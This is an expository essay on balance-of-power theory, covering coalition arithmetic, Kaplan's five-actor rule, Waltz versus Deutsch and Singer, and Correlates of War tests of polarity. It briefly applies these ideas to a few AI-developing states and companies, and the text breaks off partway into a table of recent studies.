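# Balance-of-power models with two, three and five actors, and what they imply for a few AI powers

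## What balance-of-power models describe, and three meanings of stability

Balance-of-power theory describes how independent states, with no government above them, keep any one of them from dominating the rest. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, a survey of research on the causes of war, says the core of the theory is that the great powers want above all to avoid hegemony, the dominance of a single state, and so they arm and form alliances against whichever state comes closest to it. Most writers on the subject have had Europe in mind, and their standard cases are the coalitions against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and then Hitler.

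From the 1950s, some theorists began to build formal models of the balance of power. They represented states as players and military strength as a number, and worked out which divisions of strength allow every player to survive. The same question now arises about the few states and companies that lead in artificial intelligence. The answers depend a good deal on what a theorist means by "stable", a word that writers on the subject have used in at least three senses.

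### The setting

The models start from anarchy, which Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, defines as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force", not as disorder. Levy's definition adds that no authority enforces agreements, so a promise between two states lasts only as long as both find it worth keeping. Waltz treats each state as a single decision-maker that wants at least to survive. He ignores its form of government and ideology, much as an economist can study a market without a theory of how each firm works internally.

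*Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) describes a contest over one endlessly divisible resource. Each state tries to get as much of it as it can, and the amount it holds also measures its ability to defeat an adversary. The two political scientists had already used this set-up in a book with Gregory Rose. A chapter of that book, *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* (1989), starts from a game with one explicit rule, that any player can overcome a weaker one. Luck plays no part, and distance and the cost of fighting come in only later in the book. Niou and Ordeshook compare their simplified world to the frictionless planes of physics.

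The boldest simplification is probably that everyone can see how strong everyone else is. *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (Gulick, 1955) lists measurable power among the assumptions that the older writers made without much argument. Gulick thought that a statesman of 1750 or 1815 who knew the size of a foreign state's army, its commanders and its ruler's wealth could probably judge that state's power better than a statesman of the 1950s could.

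### Actors, coalitions and polarity

An *actor* is a player, such as a state or a company, that decides for itself and that others can attack or eliminate. A *resource vector* lists what each actor holds. In the vector (40, 35, 25), actor 1 has 40 units, actor 2 has 35 and actor 3 has 25. The letter r stands for one actor's amount and R for the total, here 100. This vector and the others below are illustrations. A *coalition* is any set of actors that pool their resources. Actors 2 and 3 together have 60 units, so they can defeat actor 1, although it is stronger than either of them alone.

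An actor with more than half of all resources is *predominant*. In (55, 25, 20), actor 1 is predominant because its two rivals have only 45 units between them. Exactly half is not enough, because in (50, 30, 20) an alliance of the two smaller actors is as strong as actor 1, and neither side can beat the other.

A *minimal winning coalition* has more than half of all resources and would lose that majority if any member left. An *essential actor* belongs to at least one such coalition. Small differences in resources can decide whether an actor is essential, as two examples with four actors show. In both, a coalition needs more than 50 units to win.

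| Coalition | In (40, 30, 20, 10) | In (40, 35, 20, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Actors 1 and 2 | 70: minimal winning | 75: minimal winning |
| Actors 1 and 3 | 60: minimal winning | 60: minimal winning |
| Actors 1 and 4 | 50: not a majority | 45: not a majority |
| Actors 2 and 3 | 50: not a majority | 55: minimal winning |
| Actors 2, 3 and 4 | 60: minimal winning | 60: wins, but does not need actor 4 |

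With 10 units, actor 4 is essential, because actors 2 and 3 cannot defeat actor 1 without it. If 5 of those units move to actor 2, actor 4 still has half its resources, but no other actor needs it as an ally. This property is the basis of Niou and Ordeshook's theorem about which actors can survive, in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986).

*Polarity* is the number of great powers in a system, which may be much smaller than the number of actors. A vector such as (45, 40, 5, 5, 5) has five actors but is *bipolar*, since only two count as great powers. (30, 28, 26, 8, 8) is *tripolar*, and (22, 21, 20, 19, 18) is *multipolar*. No fixed threshold separates a great power from a lesser one. Wagner (1986) points out in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* that some writers instead call a system bipolar when its alliances form two camps, however many great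 powers it contains. Europe in 1914 was bipolar in that sense, with the Triple Alliance facing the Triple Entente, but multipolar by the number of great powers. Here polarity always means the number of great powers.

### Survival, division and peace

*System stability* means that nobody can eliminate an actor against its will. *Resource stability* means that no actor or coalition can force a change in how resources are divided. *Peace* means that no fighting occurs. Niou and Ordeshook distinguished the first two in 1986, and Niou, Ordeshook and Rose restated them in political terms in *The Balance of Power* (1989): a system has system stability when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty, and resource stability when the division of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others.

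A resource-stable system is also system stable, because if nobody can take anything from anybody, nobody can take everything. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls such a system "frozen". A system can be system stable without being resource stable, because actors can be safe from elimination and still lose a large part of what they own.

A war can do that. If actors 1 and 2 start from (40, 35, 25), attack actor 3 and seize 10 units each, the vector becomes (50, 45, 5). If actor 1 then takes even one more unit, it becomes predominant, and actor 2 will be its next victim. Actor 2 therefore does better to change sides, since its 45 units and actor 3's remaining 5 are just enough to hold off actor 1. Actor 3 survives, but it has lost four fifths of its resources. Wagner found this mechanism in the 1986 model, where allies cannot stop one another from exploiting the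 division of a victim's resources, and their distrust helps to keep the victim independent. Wagner offers the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over occupied Germany as a possible example.

Actor 3 could also have seen the attack coming and handed 10 units to actor 1 in advance, making the vector (50, 35, 15). Actor 1 would then have half the resources, and actor 2 would not help it gain more. There would be no war and all three actors would survive, but actor 3 would have given up 40 per cent of its resources under threat. It would still do better than in the war, which left it with 5 units. Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with independently noticing that a threatened actor would prefer such a transfer if the rules allowed it.

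Actors can even be eliminated peacefully. In (60, 25, 15) the two weaker actors have no hope of winning, even together, and may surrender without resistance. Germany annexed Austria this way in March 1938. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, quoted in Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), argued more generally that a much stronger side gets what it wants without fighting, and that the weaker side would be foolish to resist. Organski offered this as a reason to expect peace when one side is far ahead, but it also gives the weaker side reason to expect demands.

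Resource stability does not rule out war. Two actors at (50, 50) cannot take anything from each other, but a government that overrates its own army may still attack, and the fighting may end at the old border with both sides poorer. A model in which all actors know each other's strength and intentions excludes such wars. Powell's model of two bargaining states allows them by making each state unsure how willing the other is to fight. Without that uncertainty, war never occurs in the model.

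A frozen system can also stop being frozen when economies grow at different rates. If actor 1 in (50, 30, 20) grows by 10 per cent while the others stay the same size, it has 55 of the 105 units. That is more than half, so it can eliminate either rival, even though no actor has made a hostile move.

### How the three goals became mixed

Statesmen and scholars have defended the balance of power on each of these grounds, often without saying which. In the treaty they signed at Utrecht in July 1713, Britain and Spain sought "the peace and tranquillity of Christendom by an equal balance of power" (cited in the online encyclopedia EHNE). Gulick concluded that the classical writers' basic aim was the survival of independent states, and listed war among the means to it. Schroeder (1975), in *The "Balance of Power" System*, gives the two aims together, with an equilibrium as the best way both to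 prevent violent conflict and to protect each state's independence.

The European balance of power has a good claim to success at preventing domination, but it did badly at keeping the peace. According to the theory's defenders, balancing almost always prevented hegemony over the past five centuries, either because a would-be hegemon feared the coalition that would form against it or because that coalition defeated it. Levy counts an average of one war between great powers per decade over the same period. Some of those wars also count as successes in preventing domination, because in them a coalition defeated a would-be hegemon.

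The Cold War debate about polarity had the same problem. Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers to several. But their definition of stability required not only that no large-scale war occur, but also that the system keep its essential features, that no nation become dominant and that most members survive. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and the definition gives no rule for weighing them.

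Waltz reached the opposite conclusion. With two great powers, each knows who threatens it and responds at once, so the typical error is overreaction. With several, a government can misjudge who will oppose it, and Waltz considers this the greater evil because it is more likely to lead to war between great powers. He thought overreaction would at worst lead to some unnecessary arms and "possibly the fighting of limited wars". Because his standard is war between great powers, his comparison gives little weight to limited wars, which can be catastrophic for the countries where they take place. The article *International Subsystems* contrasts Waltz with Morton Kaplan, who codified the classical theory and held that multipolar systems are more stable. Kaplan asked whether such a system can keep itself going, and thought it needed at least five great powers to do so. He and Waltz could both have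 been right, since they judged stability by different tests.

Levy finds a similar mismatch between balance-of-power theorists and a rival school that expects peace under a single leading state. Most balance-of-power theorists use "hegemony" to mean dominance in Europe through land armies, while the rival school usually means dominance in world finance, trade and naval power. Nineteenth-century Britain was a hegemon in the second sense but not the first, so evidence about Britain does little to show which school is right.

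Careful definitions would not have ended every dispute, though. Powell describes a long argument in which both sides use "stable" to mean that war is unlikely, but disagree about whether an even or an uneven division of power makes war less likely. As one state weakens, it becomes readier to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, observes that scholars have defended every possible relation between the distribution of power and the likelihood of war, and argues that each follows from some plausible set of premises.

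### When one goal costs another

The choice of goal matters for policy because a measure that serves one goal can damage another. A war to rescue a threatened state, for example, may preserve that state at the expense of peace. An alliance meant to deter war can also spread it. In Waltz's account of 1914, Germany would have been left alone in the middle of Europe if Austria-Hungary had collapsed, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. Each government was protecting an ally whose survival it thought it needed.

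Compensation has the opposite fault. Schroeder describes this practice, in which whenever one state gained territory, the others received similar gains. This keeps the great powers level with one another and removes a reason for them to fight, but the territory has to be taken from someone else. Suppose that three great powers and a small neighbour stand at (31, 31, 29, 9), and each great power takes 3 units from the neighbour. The result, (34, 34, 32, 0), barely changes the balance among the three but eliminates the fourth actor. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland in three steps from 1772 to 1795, until no Polish state remained.

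Wagner's surprising 1986 result is that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make an international system less stable. The war over (40, 35, 25) suggests why. Actor 3 survived because actor 2 could not trust actor 1 to stop. If actors 1 and 2 could bind themselves to divide up actor 3 and then leave each other alone, actor 2 would have no reason to change sides, and nobody would save actor 3. An enforceable promise by all three never to attack would instead protect actor 3. Whether a treaty protects the weak therefore depends on who can sign it and what it binds them to do.

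### Why the question now concerns AI

Theorists built balance-of-power models for states, but the development of advanced AI has some of the same features. A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and most of these companies are in the United States and China. Training and running these systems takes a great deal of *compute*, the computing capacity of specialised chips in data centres, and the expense keeps the number of leading developers small. No authority stands above the two states, but the companies are subject to governments that can enforce contracts and prosecute theft. Anarchy therefore describes the rivalry between the United States and China better than the rivalry between two firms in California.

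Relative strength in AI can also change much faster than relative military or economic strength usually does. Training produces *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. A thief can therefore gain in days what took the developer months to produce, while the developer keeps the original. Strength can also change suddenly through *self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems can then speed up further research. To compare the speeds, consider an actor with 40 of 100 units, which becomes predominant once it has outgrown its rivals by a factor of more than 1.5. A state whose economy grows by 3 per cent a year while the others grow by 1 per cent needs about 21 years for that. An AI developer whose resources double every year while its rivals' do not grow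 needs about seven months, and any coalition against it would have to form in that time.

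## The five-actor rule, 1957 to 1975

Whether a coalition can stop a rising actor depends partly on how many other actors are free to join it. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the American political scientist Morton Kaplan described six types of international system. One of them, the "balance of power" system, resembles Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Kaplan held that it needs at least five "essential national actors". By "essential" he meant roughly what other writers mean by a great power, not a member of a minimal winning coalition.

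### Kaplan's six rules

Kaplan's great powers follow six rules of conduct, here in paraphrase:

1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase them.
3. Stop fighting before you eliminate another great power.
4. Oppose any actor or coalition that is moving towards predominance over the rest.
5. Restrain any actor that wants to organise the system on a supranational principle, above the separate states.
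6. Let a defeated great power return as an acceptable partner, or bring a lesser state up to replace it.

These rules protect the system itself: the number of great powers, the limits on what a victor takes, and the habit of forming short alliances and changing them. They are not meant to keep the peace, since under the second, states go to war for gain, and they do not freeze the division of resources. Kaplan's stability is therefore closest to system stability, though it requires more than the survival of each actor.

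The rules also conflict. A state must fight whenever it can gain, but stop at the point where it could gain most. In *Theoretical Systems and Political Realities* (1958), a review of the book, the economist Boulding complained that Kaplan explains neither how states come to accept the rules nor how a state becomes essential. He remarked that eighteenth-century Poland "clearly did not make the club" of essential states.

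### Why two, three and four seem too few

Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, called the minimum of five a regularity of the model but did not derive it. One can still build a case for it from the rules by assuming that all actors are equally strong, the larger side wins, and one actor turns aggressor. The table illustrates this case with the percentage of all resources on each side, listing the aggressor's side first.

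| Equal actors | All the others unite against the aggressor | One of the others joins the aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50–50 | nobody is left to resist |
| 3 | 33–67 | 67–33 |
| 4 | 25–75 | 50–50 |
| 5 | 20–80 | 40–60 |
| 6 | 17–83 | 33–67 |

With two actors, neither can find an ally. Both are safe if they are equal, but at (52, 48) the stronger is already predominant and nobody is left to apply the fourth rule.

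Three actors can form a coalition, but any two of them can also attack the third. If they eliminate it, the system is back to two actors. The victim survives only if one attacker changes sides in time, as actor 2 did in the (40, 35, 25) war described earlier. That rescue depends on a single actor, which may be exhausted, hostile to the victim or slow to see the danger.

With four actors, the defenders can lose one ally to the aggressor and still force a draw. But if the actors split two against two, no one is left to break the tie, and the two alliances may become permanent. Five is the smallest number at which the defenders can lose one expected ally and still win, because a threatened actor can win with help from any two of the three remaining actors.

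The fifth actor can also serve as a *balancer*, a power that stays out of both alliances and joins whichever is weaker. Writers usually had Britain in mind. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz reports the conventional view that alliances need at least four powers to work and that a balancer requires a fifth. He doubted that states could rely much on a balancer. A balancer with 20 units of power can decide a contest between camps of 43 and 37, but not one between 55 and 25. It must also want nothing for itself, or it will help whichever side offers it more.

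Defeated actors have to be readmitted because otherwise the number of actors falls with every war. Suppose three of five equal actors destroy a fourth while the fifth stays out. Their resource shares go from (20, 20, 20, 20, 20) to roughly (27, 27, 27, 20, 0). If the same three then destroy the fifth, each has a third of all resources, and when two of them destroy the other, the result is (50, 50). Three wars have reduced five actors to two, although no actor ever held more than half. A rule requiring states only to resist a would-be hegemon would not have prevented this, so the system depends on the rules that require them to spare a defeated actor and readmit it.

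A readmitted enemy can also soon become a useful ally. In January 1815, nine months after Napoleon's first abdication, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Russia and Prussia at the Congress of Vienna. Kaplan cited the Congress as an example of the shifts in alliance that the model predicts, but added that the model cannot predict which states will end up on which side.

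### Burns's odd number and the table-stakes game

Arthur Lee Burns, a political scientist in Canberra, arrived at five by a different argument in the same year. In *From Balance to Deterrence*, Burns (1957) imagined a world of three powers called Red, Yellow and Blue, and asked how new weapons affect relations among them. He argued that the closer two powers become, the more pressure each puts on everyone outside the alliance. If Red and Yellow become allies, Blue has reason to look for an ally too, and in a larger world this process tends towards two opposing blocs. The most stable arrangement would then be five, or some larger odd number, of independent and about equally strong powers, because they do not divide easily into two equal sides.

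Stability here means that alliances stay fluid, even if no power is safe. Five equal powers cannot split evenly, so whenever all of them take sides, one side has at least 60 per cent of the resources and can beat the other. If the larger side always wins, an even split at least protects everybody for the moment. Burns's preference for odd numbers therefore makes sense only if the larger side does not press its advantage, as Kaplan's third rule requires. Burns also thought that nuclear deterrence was displacing the older mechanism, so his preference for five applied mainly to a system that was disappearing.

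Kaplan admitted in 1961 that no game model had yet shown that ambitious players would hold back. To show this, a computer would have had to anticipate every strategy and counterstrategy for every possible division of the spoils, which was impracticable at the time. O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) accordingly places Kaplan's 1957 book among works that explain the principles of games and suggest that these principles might lead to a model.

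As a substitute, Kaplan, Burns and Quandt (1960), in *Theoretical Analysis of the "Balance of Power"*, designed a competitive game for people to play. They offered it as a way to play out models whose implications are hard to work out on paper, not as a model of world politics. They called it a "table-stakes" game, after the poker rule that players can bet only what they have in front of them. They assumed that human players would discard the least promising strategies and divisions of spoils without examining them, and that repeated play would narrow what remained to the equilibrium strategies.

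The experimenters could change the number of players, their military strength and how fast their economies grew. They could tell some players to deceive the others or to keep to a fixed style, and they could raise the reward for risky moves or for seeking hegemony. Comparing games with three, four and five players would have tested the five-actor rule directly. But according to Kaplan, nobody had used the game systematically by 1961, so it had not yet produced evidence for or against the rule. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because players may spare a loser out of habit or good manners. Kaplan wanted to vary the players' instructions partly to separate this cultural restraint from strategy.

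Kaplan also proposed historical tests. Researchers could compare the Greek city-states, the Italian city-states and Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and ask why some of these systems collapsed in a "roll-up", in which the great powers disappear one after another, while others lasted. But it was hard to decide when a state had followed the rules. In 1957 Kaplan wrote that Britain and France broke every rule except the third in the 1930s. In 1961 he observed that Britain had increased its capabilities under Stanley Baldwin and acted against Germany under Neville Chamberlain, though inadequately both times. Kaplan admitted that if a half-hearted effort can count as either following or breaking a rule, the rules fit almost any history.

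### Deutsch and Singer on attention

In 1964 Karl Deutsch of Yale and David Singer of the University of Michigan gave a different reason to prefer several great powers. They were concerned mainly with how often such a system goes to war and how severe the wars are, rather than with whether it survives, which had been Kaplan's question.

They began by counting the pairs of actors. Among n actors there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two actors have one relationship and five have ten. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) summarises the effects they expected. With only two camps, every quarrel sets the same opponents against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With several powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely.

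The other half of the argument is that a government can watch and react to only so much abroad. If it divides its attention equally among its n−1 rivals, each gets a share of 1/(n−1). Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before moving towards armed conflict with that rival, so that extra actors make such conflict less likely.

The first three columns below follow from these two formulas. The last two give the expected number of wars relative to a system of two, and illustrate how much it depends on the link between attention and war. The first of these assumes that a pair's risk of war is proportional to the share of attention, and the second that it is proportional to the product of the two sides' shares.

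| Actors | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Wars, if risk follows the share | Wars, if risk follows the product of both shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 15 | 20% | 3.00 | 0.60 |

If the risk of war between two actors falls only in proportion to the attention they pay each other, adding actors means more wars, because the number of pairs grows faster than the attention per pair shrinks. The conclusion that war becomes rarer holds only if risk falls faster than attention. That could happen if war requires two governments to be focused on each other, or if rivals leave each other alone once attention drops below some threshold.

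The largest drop in attention in the table comes between two actors and three, and nothing special happens at five. Five stands out only if conflict needs a minimum share of a government's attention and that minimum falls within a certain range. If the minimum is 30 per cent, five is the smallest number of actors at which every rival gets less than that. At 40 per cent the number would be four, and at 22 per cent it would be six.

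Deutsch and Singer applied the same reasoning to arms races, using equations by the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson that describe how two countries' armaments grow in response to each other. Divided attention should weaken the response, but again this depends on how the threats add up. Suppose that each actor holds 100 units of arms and sets next year's level at 1.2 times the arms it takes into account. With two actors, both go to 120. With five, each gives a quarter of its attention to each of four rivals, so it takes into account four quarters of 100, which is still 100, and also goes to 120. The race slows only if an actor can use the same forces against whichever rival turns hostile, and so need not prepare for all of them together.

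Alliances can also undo the benefit of having more powers. The six European powers in the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente had fifteen pairwise relationships, but on paper the alliances sorted these into six friendships and nine rivalries. Wayman therefore separates the distribution of power from the clustering of friends and enemies. The moderating effect that Deutsch and Singer describe comes from loose alignments, and the number of great powers is a poor guide to how loose alignments are. Cross-cutting ties do not always reduce tension either. A state threatened on one issue may inflame another issue to split its opponents. In Wayman's example, the Soviet Union won favour with militant Arab governments by arming them against Israel.

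Deutsch and Singer expected a multipolar system to destroy itself in the long run, because actors disappear and need not be replaced. They cited Arnold Toynbee's account of Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. But they thought a tight bipolar system was considerably more dangerous in both the short and the long run. In their view, a shift towards more great powers in the 1960s might at least give states time to find a better basis for world order, provided that nuclear weapons spread slowly. Their argument did not consider radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons.

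### Waltz's case for two

Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, also published in 1964, and developed the argument in his 1979 book. He accepted that attention divides as the number of powers grows, but expected this to cause more of the misjudgements he blamed for great-power wars. Divided attention therefore helps if great powers fight mainly because two of them become obsessed with each other, but hurts if they fight mainly because they miscalculate. The same government can do both, and neither side in 1964 had a way to measure which was more common.

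Waltz's argument about allies is stronger. In a multipolar system a state gains security largely by adding other states' forces to its own, and it can lose those forces, whereas each leader in a bipolar system relies mainly on its own efforts. For example, in the multipolar vector (22, 21, 20, 19, 18), a coalition of actors 1, 4 and 5 has 59 units. If actor 4 changes sides, the coalition drops to 40 and faces 60. In the bipolar vector (45, 40, 5, 5, 5), actor 1 and two small allies have 55 units, and if one ally changes sides, actor 1 and the remaining ally still have 50.

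Because a great power can do without its small allies, it can restrain them. The United States forced Britain and France to give up their seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956, and Wayman recounts that Waltz cited this as evidence that a superpower can control its reckless allies. Germany had no such control over Austria-Hungary in 1914. Waltz also observed that the balance between the two superpowers stayed largely intact when China joined the Soviet camp and when it later left.

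Waltz's conclusion does not quite follow from the arithmetic. In the bipolar example, the small ally's 5 units turn a winning majority into a draw. If the larger side always wins, both leaders should compete fiercely for such allies, and in the Cold War they often did. His conclusion holds only if a narrow margin does not decide the outcome. Nuclear weapons came close to guaranteeing this, because each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. Waltz cited that capability in 1964 as a reason why neither would strike. But the two-power system and nuclear weapons arrived together, and there was only one such system to observe, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the Cold War's peace.

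Waltz also changed his test of stability. In 1964 he was concerned above all with avoiding highly destructive war. In 1979 he called a system stable if it remained anarchic and the number of principal powers did not change, which is much closer to Kaplan's idea. The two tests can give different results. The bipolar system met the 1964 test but not the 1979 one, because it ended without a war between its two leading powers when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Europe's multipolar system was often at war but lasted a long time, so it met only the 1979 test.

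### Where the number five comes from

The argument about spare allies can be generalised, again as an illustration. If there are n equal actors and k expected allies go over to the aggressor, the aggressor's side has k+1 members and the defenders have n−k−1. The defenders outnumber the aggressor's side, and so win, if n is at least 2k+3. Three actors are therefore enough when every ally is reliable, but one defection raises the minimum to five and two raise it to seven. Kaplan's choice of five amounts to assuming that a prudent state should plan for exactly one disloyal ally, which is a reasonable rule of thumb based on a judgement about diplomacy, not a mathematical result.

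If the defenders need only a draw to survive, the minimum number of actors that can cope with k defections falls by one, to 2k+2. A state that only wants to survive one defection therefore needs four actors in the system instead of five.

Equality of strength matters just as much. If five actors have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 units, the first two can combine their 55 units and defeat the other three. To judge whether a system is safe, one must know how strong each great power is as well as how many there are. Game theorists took up the question of relative strength in the 1980s, and their results contradicted the five-actor rule. Wagner, for example, showed that systems of two, three, four and five actors can all be stable.

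The most important assumption is that victors show restraint. Five actors remain five only if the victors spare the loser, as Kaplan's rules require. If restraint is in a state's interest because a defeated enemy may later become an ally, selfish states will practise it without being told to, and the rules follow from self-interest. Otherwise, the rules only describe how well-behaved states acted in one period of European history. Kaplan still treated this as an open question in 1961, when he asked whether a system of "power-mad" dictatorships would be rationally forced to adopt the same rules.

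Governments also cannot simply choose how many great powers there will be. Boulding thought the book's most serious omission was that it did not explain what determines the size of a state. When communication and organisation improve, larger states become workable, and they absorb smaller ones much as large firms take over a market. On that view, a system of five great powers lasts as long as the technology of the time favours states of about their size.

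## Statistical tests of bipolar and multipolar systems, 1968 to today

Waltz expected a system with two great powers to be more peaceful, while Deutsch and Singer expected this of a system with several. Singer founded the Correlates of War project to compile a reliable list of wars, which researchers could use to check both claims. The project's database covers wars and national capabilities since 1816, and most later studies have used it.

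The early tests found opposite patterns in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In 1968 J. David Singer and Melvin Small compared alliances with the wars that followed them. Tighter alliance blocs were associated with more war in the twentieth century and less in the nineteenth. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey studied capabilities instead. For each five-year period from 1820 to 1965, they compared the concentration of power among the major powers with the number of nation-months of war (one nation-month is one state at war for one month). The nineteenth century had less war when power was evenly spread, and the twentieth had less when it was concentrated.

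### Counting the bipolar systems

Depending on the definition, the record since 1816 contains no bipolar system, one, or about a century of bipolar years.

The Correlates of War list of major powers always has between four and eight members, so a researcher who measures polarity by the length of this list finds no year with two or three great powers. During the Cold War the list includes Britain, France and, from 1950, China. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers from 1946 to 1989, which gives one bipolar system lasting 44 years. Wayman called power bipolar whenever the two strongest states held more than half of all major-power capabilities. By that rule, power was bipolar for 66 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1965, or about 99 years, at most 20 of them during the Cold War.

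Concentration is a separate variable. The index used in 1972 is the standard deviation of the powers' shares divided by the largest value possible for that number of powers. If n powers hold shares s₁ to sₙ, the index is √[(Σs² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]. It is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one power has everything. The table illustrates the measures with five invented systems.

| Resources | Actors | Share of the top two | Concentration |
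|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| (20, 20, 20, 20, 20) | 5 | 40% | 0 |
| (30, 22, 18, 16, 14) | 5 | 52% | 0.14 |
| (45, 40, 5, 5, 5) | 5 | 85% | 0.46 |
| (60, 10, 10, 10, 10) | 5 | 70% | 0.50 |

The index does not distinguish two equal actors from five equal actors, and it gives nearly the same value to a world with two dominant actors as to a world with one. Wayman's rule classifies the third system as bipolar, although its second actor is not much stronger than its third. The two measures agree more closely in historical data than in these examples, since Wayman found a correlation of 0.90 between the top-two share and the concentration index. But neither measure counts great powers, and a finding about one measure need not hold for the other.

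Geller and Singer (1998), in *War-prone systems*, trace much of the confusion in this literature to two senses of "polarity", one based on great powers and the other on alliance blocs. Wayman measured the two separately and found almost no correlation (0.01) between the top-two share and the looseness of alliances from 1815 to 1965.

Scholars also disagree on how to classify particular years, including the present. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review of the polarity debate, found that three analyses classified 1919 in three different ways: unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar. The review describes today's system as unbalanced multipolar, with the United States and China ahead of several capable middle powers, while *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes it as tripolar, with Russia as the third power.

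### Fewer wars or smaller ones

In Wayman's data, the years in which power was multipolar made up 34 per cent of the period but contained only 27 per cent of the wars involving major powers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The wars differed much more in size. Measured in nation-months, three quarters of those that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, compared with one quarter of those that began under bipolarity. The gap narrows but does not disappear if one changes the cutoff between large and small wars or between bipolarity and multipolarity.

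This contradicted several scholars' expectations. Michael Haas had written in 1970 that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars, and Richard Rosecrance had thought a multipolar world would probably have more conflicts, though possibly less important ones. Wayman suspected that Haas had classified whole historical systems by impression, without separating power from alliances.

Even if we compare only how often wars occur, the result depends on what we divide by. Monteiro uses great-power years, in which each great power counts once for every year it exists. For illustration, the last two rows of this table show the same wars divided by calendar years.

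| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Bipolar and multipolar systems had almost the same rate of these wars per great-power year. The multipolar world had nearly four times as many per calendar year, largely because it had about six great powers at a time instead of two. The first rate is more relevant to a government assessing its own risk of war, and the second to a neutral country that fears any war involving a great power. Neither rate is limited to wars between great powers. The only two great powers on the list after 1945 were the United States and the Soviet Union, and they did not fight a war against each other.

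### Why the sign changes

Wayman also looked at alliances and found the same reversal between centuries that Singer and Small had found. He divided the number of separate blocs and unallied major powers by the number of major powers, so a value of 1 means there are no blocs. A rise in this ratio over five years correlated with less war in the next five years in the twentieth century (−0.48), but with more war in the nineteenth (0.31).

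One possible reason is that fear affects both alliances and war. When nineteenth-century governments expected a war, they may have left their blocs to keep their options open. Loose alliances would then precede war without causing it. Wayman suggested this explanation but could not test it, because no measure of hostility between governments covered the whole period.

Bueno de Mesquita had reported the opposite sign for the twentieth century in a 1975 study. He counted the possible pairings between alliance clusters and found that more pairings went with more war in the following five years (0.32), as did an increase in pairings (0.52). But he counted clusters among all states, not just the great powers. In 1960 one of his clusters consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the other ten raised the number of pairings from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. By his measure the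 1950s were among the four most multipolar decades, while by Wayman's they were the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars. Wayman's count is more sensible for a question about great-power war.

In 1978 Bueno de Mesquita questioned the assumption behind most of these tests, that leaders as a group either seek or avoid risk when they are uncertain. He supposed that some leaders seek risk and others avoid it, and that uncertainty comes from changes in the system's structure, whatever that structure is. Over about a century and a half of wars, he found no support for the usual hypotheses about polarity, but in the twentieth century the occurrence and length of wars were closely linked to a tightening of alliances. Also in 1978, Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich reduced the theories to a single variable, the number of alliance clusters containing a major power plus the number of major powers outside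 any cluster. Wayman reads their results as support for the view that the number of independent actors may not matter much.

Results can also conflict because the true relation is not a straight line. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found an inverted U, with wars most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both ends. For example, suppose the number of wars per decade is 10c(1 − c), where c is concentration. The number rises from 1.6 at c = 0.2 to 2.4 at c = 0.4, and falls from 2.4 at c = 0.6 to 1.6 at c = 0.8. A researcher with data from only the lower range would conclude that concentration causes war, while one with data from only the upper range would conclude that it prevents war. A researcher who fitted a straight line through all four points would conclude that concentration makes no difference.

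The two centuries do not fall neatly at opposite ends of the curve, so the curve may not explain the difference between them. In Wayman's data, concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War. Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depends on the level of the other. If that is right, we cannot say whether more great powers are safer without knowing how unequal they are.

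### Tests since 2000

Newer studies use better statistical methods, but they measure different things. Travlos (2020), in *Publication Summary*, describes a study with Daniel Geller that treated each year of the international system as one case. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, studied how long wars last. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama dissertation, tested several scholars' definitions of polarity with one research design. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, studied only the United States.

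| Study | Period and unit | Polarity | Conflict | Result |
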